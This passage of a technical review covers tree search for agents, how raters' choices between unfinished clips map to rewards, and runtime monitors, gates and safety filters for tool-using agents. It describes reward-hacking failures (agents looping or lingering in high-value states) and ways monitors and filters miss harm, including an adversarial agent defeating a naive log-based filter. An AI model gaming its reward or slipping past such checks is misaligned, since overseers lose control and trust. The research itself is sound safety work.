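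For software tasks, restoring the environment is easier because a program can save a copy of the project folder. *SWE-Replay* (2026) keeps earlier attempts, restores the folder to just before a promising step, and has the agent try something else from there. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, have the agent read a short summary of every saved state, pick one to continue from, and write an instruction for the next stretch of work. They don't score each state separately because, they argue, such a score can't account for what other branches reveal later.

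On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, a trained 9-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent, a system that delegates subtasks but can't return to earlier states. Much of this difference came from how FoldAgent divided the work, since it reached 49.5% with a better prompt and no additional training. TreeFlex took 29 minutes per attempt, compared with 6 for the trained FoldAgent and 22 for FoldAgent with the better prompt.

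Surprisingly, training reduced the share of software runs in which the TreeFlex agent returned to an earlier state from 43% to 12%, while the success rate rose from 51.1% to 54.9%. So most of the benefit on these tasks probably doesn't come from exploring alternatives. Splitting the work into stretches with saved states in between may help by itself.

The results on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions that require combining several documents, are better evidence for search. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly with TreeFlex and 41.5% with an ordinary agent. The majority answer of five ordinary runs, which together used almost as many document searches and reads as one TreeFlex run, was correct for 44.0%. Repeated sampling didn't catch up with search here, unlike in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. With eight attempts each, TreeFlex found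 the right answer at least once for 66% of the questions and the ordinary agent for 56%. The ordinary agent mostly reopened the same documents, so its attempts were much less varied than independent solutions to a math problem.

### Actions that can't be undone

Many web agents return to an earlier page by starting over and repeating the actions that led there. This works for scrolling and following links, but starting over doesn't restore an item the agent has deleted, and repeating a purchase would buy the product twice.

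Dihan and colleagues therefore postpone risky actions while safe ones are available. Before a click, a simple rule flags most buttons as risky. After the click, the program checks the network requests to see whether the click changed data on the server. Only about 37% of the flagged actions did. When an action has changed data, the search discards all earlier states and makes the current page its new root. To go back safely, the agent repeats its actions in a separate browser tab and stops if a page differs from the saved version.

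The second check keeps the search from relying on states that no longer exist, but it doesn't protect the user, because the change has already happened. In the disk cleanup episode, a search that tried the deletion to score it would have destroyed the files before it had selected an action.

A tree search therefore needs either an environment it can reset or a way to predict results without acting. Restoring a copy of the folder would be enough to reset the cleanup, but it wouldn't undo an email or a payment. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a common alternative in which a language model serves as a world model, predicting the state each action would lead to. The scores then also depend on those predictions, and a search will tend to favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, for the same reason that it favors prefixes with lucky scores.

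Irreversible actions also affect the backup rule. The maximum over a node's branches is a fair score only if the agent can still choose among them. Once the agent has actually taken one branch and can't go back, the others should no longer count.

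## How people compare fragments of behavior

Reward models for text usually learn from people's choices between whole responses. For agents, developers often have people compare two short clips of behavior instead, train a reward model on those choices, and then train the agent to maximize the model's score. Clips are convenient because people can compare a few seconds of driving much faster than two whole trips, and each choice gives information about a smaller piece of behavior. But a clip usually stops before the task is finished, so the person has to imagine the rest, and the developers have to guess how the person imagined it.

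*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds toward the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip is better if judged only by what is on screen, since it shows no damage. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

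### Three models of what a choice means

To learn from such choices, a program needs a formula that links them to rewards. The usual approach gives each clip a score $S$ and assumes that people choose clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

A clip that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of the time. The models differ in how they define $S$. Suppose a clip runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, with reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

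The *partial return* counts only the reward inside the clip:

$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

This is the standard model. It scores a clip as though nothing followed it, much as ARGS scores a fragment of text.

The *cumulative advantage* compares each action with the best one available:

$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here the star does mean optimal, so the model assumes that the agent will act as well as possible after the clip. The score is zero if every action was optimal and negative otherwise. Knox and colleagues, who proposed this model, call the negative of this score the *regret*.

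The *bootstrapped return* adds the person's own estimate of what follows:

$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), $V$ can be any estimate, even a badly mistaken one. It is an own-continuation score in which the person imagines both the policy and how the world responds.

In the car example, suppose a crash has a penalty of 50, a scrape has a penalty of 1, and nothing else matters. Suppose also that by the end of its clip, the crash can no longer be avoided, and that the person's estimates are correct.

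| Clip | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The car that is about to crash ranks higher only by partial return. The escaping car's clip has zero regret because a scrape was the best outcome still possible when the clip began.

The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return are closely related. If actions have certain effects, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

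$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

When two clips have the same starting point and the person comparing them expects optimal behavior, the models predict the same choice unless luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high bootstrapped return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, so it lowers the cumulative advantage.

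### What people chose

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned these rewards, practiced driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

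Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57% and partial return gave them 54%, so neither model predicted individual choices well. A more direct test held the difference in partial return fixed at one or two points. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), so they weren't judging only the points earned on screen.

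The regret model, the better of the two, also needed fewer choices to learn from. With about 18 to 90 choices, it more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more, both models always did. But partial return reached that result only with a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

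Partial return can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability, while a safe action always gives 0. People who always pick the clip with more reward will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. This problem can disappear if people sometimes choose the worse clip, because the size of the difference can be inferred from how often they do so. A second problem remains even then. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step never changes a comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change the reward per step from -1 to +1, and then the best plan is never to finish.

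### Mistaking an advantage or a value for a reward

Most reward learning has assumed partial return anyway, and much of it has worked. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people choose by regret but the program assumes partial return, the program learns the optimal advantage and uses it as a reward. This is harmless if the advantage is learned perfectly. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the agent still picks the best action. Training can even be faster, because each reward already reflects the long-run consequences. The result also fits the proof by Jia and colleagues that advantages are valid step rewards.

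When an agent treats learned advantages as rewards and adds them up, errors in them can bias it toward or against finishing a task. If it can return to an earlier state with a total reward slightly above zero, it gets more reward by going in circles than by completing the task. If every such loop has a total below zero, it will try to end the task even when it should keep going. It is safer to pick the action with the highest learned advantage, without adding the advantages up. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated choices, the two approaches performed differently in only 75, and 73 of those differences were in the direction this bias predicts. Training on clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward after the end, reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

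In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) reach a much more worrying conclusion about a similar mistake. They assume that people choose by bootstrapped return. A program that assumes partial return may then mistake a state's value, meaning what people expect to follow it, for a reward for being there.

Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. After leaving, it passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 1 per step. The intermediate state leads straight to the goal, so people value it highly. If the learned reward function gives that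 state a reward of just 5, the agent can collect 5 per step by staying there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, this happens once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

One mistake is mostly harmless and the other disastrous, even though the two models can predict exactly the same choices, because the program fits a different quantity to those choices in each case. An advantage measures a change, so an agent gets no reward unless it makes progress. But an agent rewarded with a value, which measures its position, can collect that reward repeatedly by staying put. Setlur and colleagues saw the same thing with reasoning steps, when models rewarded with a strong prover's success rate kept rephrasing the question.

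Knox and colleagues (2023) also apply this reasoning to chatbots. A chatbot's response is a fragment too, because the user hasn't replied yet. Standard fine-tuning favors the response with the highest learned score and ignores later turns. This would be shortsighted if the score measured only immediate reward, but it makes sense if raters already consider where the conversation is heading, because the score is then closer to an advantage.

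### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

Both regret and partial return can lead to wrong interpretations of people's choices when those people are wrong about what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. Path A takes one step to the left edge. Path B takes two steps toward the treasure, so it incurs twice the penalty. Most people would choose B, but someone would choose A if they believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

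Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around and the robot knows this. If the robot interprets the person's choice of A in terms of cumulative advantage, it assumes that the person also knows the layout and concludes that something on the left must be valuable. Using partial return can lead to the same error. If the robot fits the bootstrapped return instead, it can learn a reward $r$ only for the treasure and a high value $V$ for the left edge, which reflects the person's mistaken belief that the grid wraps around.

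This separation is possible because some comparisons don't depend on beliefs about the future. If two clips end in the same state, $V(s_T)$ cancels, so the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. Once those rewards are known, comparisons between clips with different endings show what the person expects to happen afterward.

Marklund and Van Roy derive the general result from two axioms:

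1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones.
2. The person has some policy and some rules for the environment in mind, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that would follow from it under that policy and those rules.

The policy and rules a person imagines can be wrong. The *Alignment Theorem* states that even then, some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces all of the person's choices through the bootstrapped return. It also states that in any such pair, $r$ represents the person's preferences between complete futures. An agent that knows how the environment really works can therefore pursue the person's goal without adopting the person's mistaken assumptions.

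The second axiom includes a condition that does much of the work. In the imagined future, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on where the clip ended. The average reward per step in that future, $\bar r$, is then the same after every clip, and a clip's worth is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(r(s_t,a_t)-\bar r\right)+V(s_T)$$

The person's beliefs change $r$ only by subtracting the same constant from every step, which doesn't affect which endless future is better. If a clip could make the future permanently better or worse, there would be no single constant to subtract. A task that ends can still meet the condition if every finished run leads to the same final state with no further reward. But believing that a deletion will leave a company worse off forever would violate it.

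The theorem also assumes that there are enough varied comparisons to determine the person's preference between every pair of clips, and that the reward depends only on states the program can observe. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people, one of whom believed that the grid wraps around. The method recovered the same goal from both, but even on this small grid it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected. These simulations left out pairs that ended in the same square, and fixing the final square made learning faster.

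Unlimited data doesn't help if people choose in some other way. Marklund and Van Roy work out when each method recovers the person's goals, assuming that the agent knows the environment:

| How people choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
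| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it still fails when people with mistaken beliefs judge the quality of decisions. The delivery experiment doesn't rule out this failure. The effects of moves in that game were certain and participants had learned the rules, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people judge decisions or expected results, and it provides little evidence about mistaken beliefs.

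Another difficulty is that $V$ depends only on the last state. People probably also judge an agent by how it behaved earlier in the clip, and expect a careful agent to stay careful. The state could include the whole log, but then two different runs could never end in the same state. $V$ alone could then explain every choice between runs that start from the same point, so those comparisons would no longer reveal the reward.

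### Whose future raters imagine

The regret formula assumes that people expect the agent to behave optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal policy in the formula with the policy the person expects the agent to follow. In the paper's human study, simple prompts that changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also significantly changed their choices.

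Dandekar and colleagues argue that expecting optimal behavior can be harmful too. A car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if people choose it and training produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge. Ideally, people would judge clips with accurate beliefs about how capable the agent can become after training on their answers. This ideal is a theoretical reference point, which they don't propose computing. It matches expecting optimal behavior only under generous conditions, such as unlimited, error-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any policy. In simulations, assuming optimal behavior often led to worse agents.

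Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that people extrapolate the policy they are watching. A rater who sees a robot moving toward its goal expects it to keep going. For a clip of $L$ steps, the score is

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\left(Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L)+\xi\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $\xi$ is the rater's error, which is at most $\nu$ in size. This is the own-continuation assumption with the current policy. SP3O uses the choices to update the agent directly, without a reward model, and then collects new comparisons of the updated agent's behavior.

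The length of the clips involves a trade-off. If raters watch $N$ steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}$$

Longer clips leave less for raters to imagine, which shrinks the first term, but they also mean fewer comparisons, which increases the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 5-step clip keeps 96% of the rater's error and a 50-step clip keeps 61%. The first term shrinks only because the formula gives later rewards less weight. An agent deleting someone's files is just as bad on turn 50 as on turn 5, so for that kind of harm, a longer clip helps mainly if it shows the deletion.

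SP3O did well on simulated robots, especially in long tasks, and the best clip length increased with the number of steps that raters could watch. But no people took part in the experiments. In the robot tests, a program simulated the rater, using the rewards that the run actually earned after each clip instead of a prediction. In a language-model test, a toxicity classifier compared individual sentences without considering what followed. The experiments therefore support the training method but don't show whether people extrapolate as it assumes.

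Developers can also try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways in the delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or only reworded the question. To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control question was "Which path do you prefer?"

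| Change | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | significant | significant |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 | significant | none |
| Reword the question | 9 | small but significant | not significant |

Showing people the score worked, but real projects can't do this because they don't know the true rewards. Training people to calculate regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it was tiring. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people in the new game were already closer to regret than trained people were to partial return. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider expected results, but it significantly shifted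 them toward judging decisions instead.

In most cases, the changes also led to better learned rewards. However, training people to use partial return in the same game made the learned rewards worse, even though people followed the model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's inability to determine some rewards. Consistent raters are therefore not enough if their answers leave out information the agent needs.

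### Feedback on unfinished agent runs

Suppose two raters see only the first turn of the disk cleanup episode, where the agent compares old files. Both want to keep the files. One expects the agent to ask before deleting anything and approves, while the other expects a deletion and objects. A program that assumes partial return would treat this as a disagreement about whether comparing files is good. If most raters were optimistic, it might learn to reward the comparison, and an agent could then keep producing lists without finishing the job. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a preference between two fragments of reasoning can likewise flip if people expect a bad continuation.

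The simplest remedy is to let raters see how the runs end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs using simulated feedback, because labeling clips by partial return doesn't match human judgments. The competing models agree when complete runs share the same starting and final states and involve no chance events. However, a single judgment of a long run gives little information about which step was responsible.

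If raters have to compare unfinished runs, some pairs should end with the same files, permissions and pending actions, so that the answers depend less on what raters expect the agent to do next. Developers could also tell raters how often the agent has asked for permission at similar points, since beliefs about an agent affect people's choices. The question put to raters should specify whether to judge what has happened so far, the quality of the decisions or the likely result. These suggestions extend findings from simulations and small grid games to agents that run commands, whose misconduct raters may find much harder to foresee.

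## Requiring safety against the worst continuation

People who compare unfinished runs have to guess how they will end. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running systems against formal rules, considers every possible continuation instead. A monitor reads the run so far and gives one of three verdicts:

- violated, if no continuation can satisfy the rule
- satisfied, if every continuation satisfies it
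- undecided, in all other cases

A prefix is bad if it has already broken the rule and good if it has already satisfied it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) credits these definitions to Kupferman and Vardi. If a finished run scores 1 when it satisfies the rule and 0 when it doesn't, a bad prefix has a best-case score of 0 and a good prefix has a worst-case score of 1. An undecided prefix has a best-case score of 1 and a worst-case score of 0, but these scores don't show whether the run is more likely to satisfy the rule or break it.

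Some rules can only ever get one of the two final verdicts, and some can get neither. The theory assumes that a run may go on forever:

| Rule | Can a finite prefix violate it? | Can a finite prefix satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a backup | Yes, by deleting one | No |
| Eventually report back | No | Yes, by reporting |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Report back within 20 steps | Yes, by staying silent for 20 steps | Yes, by reporting in time |

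Even a thousand-step log can't show that an agent will never delete a backup or that it will never report, because it could do either on the next step. If the agent must answer every request, no finite log can show whether it complies, because another request could always arrive and go unanswered. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) concludes that no monitor can be useful for this last type of rule. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call a prefix ugly if no extension of it can lead to a final verdict. Adding a deadline fixes the problem, since a missed deadline is visible in a finite log.

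### What a gate can enforce

A monitor detects that an agent has deleted a backup only after the backup is gone. A gate instead checks each tool call before it executes and blocks any call that would make the prefix bad. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate that must never interfere with a rule-following agent can enforce only rules whose every violation shows up at some finite point, such as "never delete a backup".

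A gate can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If it lets the payment through, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports the same limit in a gate that refuses wrong bookings. That gate can't make the agent book the right thing, so the remaining failures are omissions.

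The gate also has to detect violations. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Checking a daily limit on transfers only requires adding up amounts, but enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to strangers depends on a judge that can be wrong about what counts as personal.

Blocking the final step is enough for deletions because the backup survives if nothing else happens. But a car heading toward a wall keeps moving, and just before the crash no available action can prevent it, so a filter has to intervene earlier.

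### The safety value of a braking car

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates how much earlier. It needs a safety margin $g(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative after a failure. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst:

$$V(s)=\min\left\{g(s),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d\in D} V(f(s,u,d))\right\}$$

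Here $u$ is the controller's action, $d$ is a disturbance from the set $D$, and $f$ gives the next state. The formula takes the minimum over time because a wide margin later doesn't make up for a crash now.

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes decelerate it at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but a wet surface may reduce this to as little as 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 25 m on the dry road and 40 m in the worst case.

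| Distance to the wall | Safety value, dry road | Safety value, worst road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | 20 m |
| 45 m | 20 m | 5 m |
| 30 m | 5 m | −10 m |

At 30 m, the car could still stop in time on a dry road. But the worst-case value is already negative, because a crash would be unavoidable on some roads within the stated limits.

The safety value assumes the best case for the controller and the worst case for the world. For a car, it assumes maximum braking from now on, even if the driver is about to accelerate. A careful driver and a sleeping one therefore get the same score at the same distance and speed. The value measures whether a rescue would still work and doesn't predict what the driver, or any other task policy, will do.

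### How a safety filter uses the value

A safety filter lets the task policy act freely as long as a rescue remains possible. At every step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter works out which states could follow, given every disturbance in the set.
3. If the safety value would be at least zero in all of them, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. Otherwise, a backup controller acts instead.

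For the car, the backup controller brakes as hard as possible. Suppose the filter checks an action every half second, and the car is 55 m from the wall. If the driver wants to accelerate at 4 m/s², the car would end up 44.5 m from the wall at 22 m/s. It could then need 48.4 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead. If the driver wants to hold the speed, the car would end up 45 m from the wall and need at most 40 m to stop, so the filter allows it. Half a second later, holding the speed again would leave 35 m, which might be less than the car needs, so the filter brakes. The car stops at least 5 m before the wall.

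The guarantee holds for any task policy, including one designed to crash the car, because the car starts with a value of at least zero and both the permitted actions and the backup controller keep it there at every step. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version that leaves the normal controller in charge until the system reaches the boundary of the unsafe set.

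The guarantee depends on three conditions. The model must correctly predict what each action does. The disturbance must stay within its assumed limits. If ice cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop, and the filter will have intervened too late. The backup must also work, which here means that the brakes function and respond in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that an alarm isn't enough without a backup and a condition for switching to it, and that no recovery policy can repair irreversible harm.

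Exact values are also hard to compute. The usual method divides the space of states into a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables give a trillion grid points. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that practical uses have been limited to about six variables. For larger systems, researchers use neural networks to estimate the value, but the guarantee for the exact value doesn't automatically cover the estimate.

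Waiting until the last moment can also make the filter's interventions abrupt. A *control barrier function* limits how quickly the safety value may fall. If the limit is 20% per step, for instance, a car with a safety value of 20 m must still have at least 16 m after the next step, so it starts to slow down earlier. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) tested a filter of this type with 83 people in a racing simulator. The filter improved safety compared with unassisted driving, and drivers felt more in control than with a filter that took over at the last moment.

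### When the worst case rules out everything

If the disturbance set also includes complete brake failure, no distance is safe at any speed above zero, and the filter will never let the car move. The calculation is correct, but its result is now the same for a good driver and a bad one, and for a wall 30 m away and one 3 km away.

Scoring an agent by the worst thing it might do next has the same problem as scoring text by its worst continuation. In the disk cleanup episode, the agent could have deleted the user's home directory before comparing any files. A filter that used this score would therefore have stopped it at the start, along with nearly every other agent with a shell.

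Reachability avoids this problem because it assumes that the backup controller takes over. If the backup is to pause the agent, comparing files is safe, since the agent can still pause afterward, but deleting files without a copy is not. The filter also needs a set of possible effects for each command, and that set can again become too wide. An installation script from the internet could do almost anything, so a filter that guards against every possibility would block it, along with much ordinary software work. Oh and colleagues describe a similar problem with robots that guard against the worst possible decisions of the people around them.

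Developers can shrink the set by changing what is possible. A script can't send files anywhere without network access, and it can't delete them if its access is read-only. Restricting access seems safer than assuming the script won't do these things, but it also prevents work that needs the network or has to change files. The other remedies keep the same possibilities and describe the likely disturbances more precisely.

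### Limiting the total disturbance

A bound that applies separately at each moment doesn't limit how long a fault can last. Suppose the brakes may fail completely, but for no more than half a second in total. A moment-by-moment bound would have to allow complete failure at every moment, so it would also allow the brakes to fail forever. If the bound limits the total failure time instead, the worst case is that the brakes fail immediately, while the car is fastest. The car then travels 10 m before braking and another 25 m while braking on a dry road, so 35 m is enough.

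*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) turns this into a score, the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure if the backup controller were in charge. On a dry road, a car 50 m from the wall would score 1.25 seconds of brake failure. The filter hands control to the backup when the score falls to a chosen budget.

They tested the budget-based filter on a simulated robot moving through a crowd of faster agents that could briefly swerve toward it. Filters with a small moment-by-moment bound weren't safe enough, and those with a large one kept the robot from making progress. The budget-based filter balanced safety and progress better than any of the moment-by-moment filters that they tried. As with other learned values, the proof covers the exact score, which their neural network only approximates.

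A budget makes sense for gusts of wind or short outages, but it is harder to justify against an attacker who can plant as many malicious instructions as they like.

### Learning which disturbances are plausible

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) estimates the disturbance set from data. The robot uses a world model to predict the results of its actions from camera images. The method allows a range of alternatives around each prediction and chooses the worst. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the size of this range on separate runs so that it should cover what happens in 99% of similar runs. A second check excludes alternatives that look unlike anything in the training data.

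In one simulation, they knew the correct answer for every state and could measure how the size of the set affected the errors:

| Disturbance set | Safe states flagged as unsafe | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated radius, second check removed | 75.9% | 0% |

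Doubling the radius caught most of the remaining dangerous states, but at the cost of flagging almost three-quarters of the safe ones.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another. Without a filter, one of its task policies succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54% (the rest ran out of time). A filter that averaged over the predictions barely changed these rates. The calibrated worst-case filter raised success to 73% and cut failures to 19%. Removing the check for implausible predictions reduced success to zero, and 43% of runs still failed. An overly pessimistic filter can therefore stop the robot from completing its task and still leave it unsafe. This may be because a backup controller trained against impossible dangers doesn't learn to handle real ones.

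On a real robot that served fried eggs from a spatula, the calibrated filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The coverage guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it wouldn't extend to an attacker who looks for inputs missing from the calibration data.

### Filters in a learned state space

Distance and speed were enough to describe the state in the car example, but no one has a comparable list of variables for spilling candy from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, let a world model learn its own internal description of the scene from images. They train a classifier to recognize spills in that description, then compute the safety value using the model's predictions.

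This can identify a spill before it becomes visible. Once the robot has pulled up the bottom of the bag too fast, the candy will fall out whatever the robot does next. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that had learned by imitation. Even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If the world model's training data lacks a certain kind of failure, the worst case it predicts may not include that failure.

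### A guardrail that can recover

A model can also learn a safety value from an agent's transcript, which is another high-dimensional observation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this with ReGuard, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model used as both the monitor and the backup controller. ReGuard learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using the smallest safety margin reached after an action as its signal. When another language model proposes an action, ReGuard estimates whether it could still recover afterward. If it estimates that it couldn't, it substitutes its own action.

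ReGuard assumes its own best actions but averages over what the environment does next. It therefore isn't a pure worst-case method, and an unlikely disaster may have little effect on the score.

In the first test, a model steered a simulated car around obstacles using only text descriptions. When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-4o reached the goal in 31.7% of runs, and a controller trained on the car's exact position reached it in 85.2%. But ReGuard overestimated its own driving, flagging only 56% of the actions from which it couldn't recover.

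Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise other models' driving and compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks unsafe outputs. The classifier had learned to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, and its only response was to stop the simulation, which a real car can't do. This gave it the lowest failure rate, but no more successful trips than the unfiltered models. Adding a separately trained recovery policy didn't help much, because the classifier usually detected danger too late to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all the models it supervised. Apparently a monitor has to be matched to its backup policy, since what the backup can do determines how early the monitor must intervene.

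The shopping test was too small to support strong conclusions. The agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the base model succeeded from five.

In the last test, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one that listened only to urgent advice. Since ReGuard received the correct action in its prompt, the test mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver. The paper's most serious limitation for computer agents is that training requires a simulator with reliable safety outcomes. A simulator for car crashes is much easier to build than one for everything a shell command might damage.

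### A certificate for any agent behind the filter

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use ordinary logs instead of a simulator to estimate how likely each result of a tool call is, with a margin for error. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the agent's situation, such as whether it has permission to write or has received confirmation, and list the possible results of each call.

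Their calculation gives an upper bound $\bar V_k(s)$ on the probability of irreversible harm within $k$ steps:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

$\mathcal D(s)$ is the set of actions that the filter permits, and $C_{s,a}$ contains all the probabilities consistent with the logs. Because a higher value now means more harm, both maxima are worst cases. The first is taken over the agent's choices, so the bound holds for every agent that stays within the permitted actions, and developers can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

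Almost any agent with an unrestricted shell would fail this kind of worst-case test. The test is informative here because the program starts by permitting every action and removes actions until the bound falls below a chosen limit. A solution always exists because halting is always permitted, but it may be only the filter that halts at once, which Baheri and Wei call "safe and useless". To avoid that result, the program gives priority to removing actions that the task rarely needs.

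Covering the whole run matters when outcomes are uncertain. A filter that checks one step at a time might accept every step that has a 1% chance of causing harm, but over 50 such steps the chance of harm reaches 39%.

The main test used a small simulated file system with five tools plus the option to halt. Harm could occur if the agent changed permissions in a production folder before getting confirmation and then wrote or deleted files there, or if it deleted files elsewhere and then sent an email. The logs contained 4,000 runs by a competent scripted agent that never did either. A filter that used the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time under this filter. When an action never appears in the logs for a given situation, Baheri and Wei's filter treats it as maximally uncertain and blocks it if harm is on the list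 of possible results. This prevented the harm while forbidding only 4.2% of situation-action combinations. Blocking everything rare in the logs was just as safe but forbade 80.2%.

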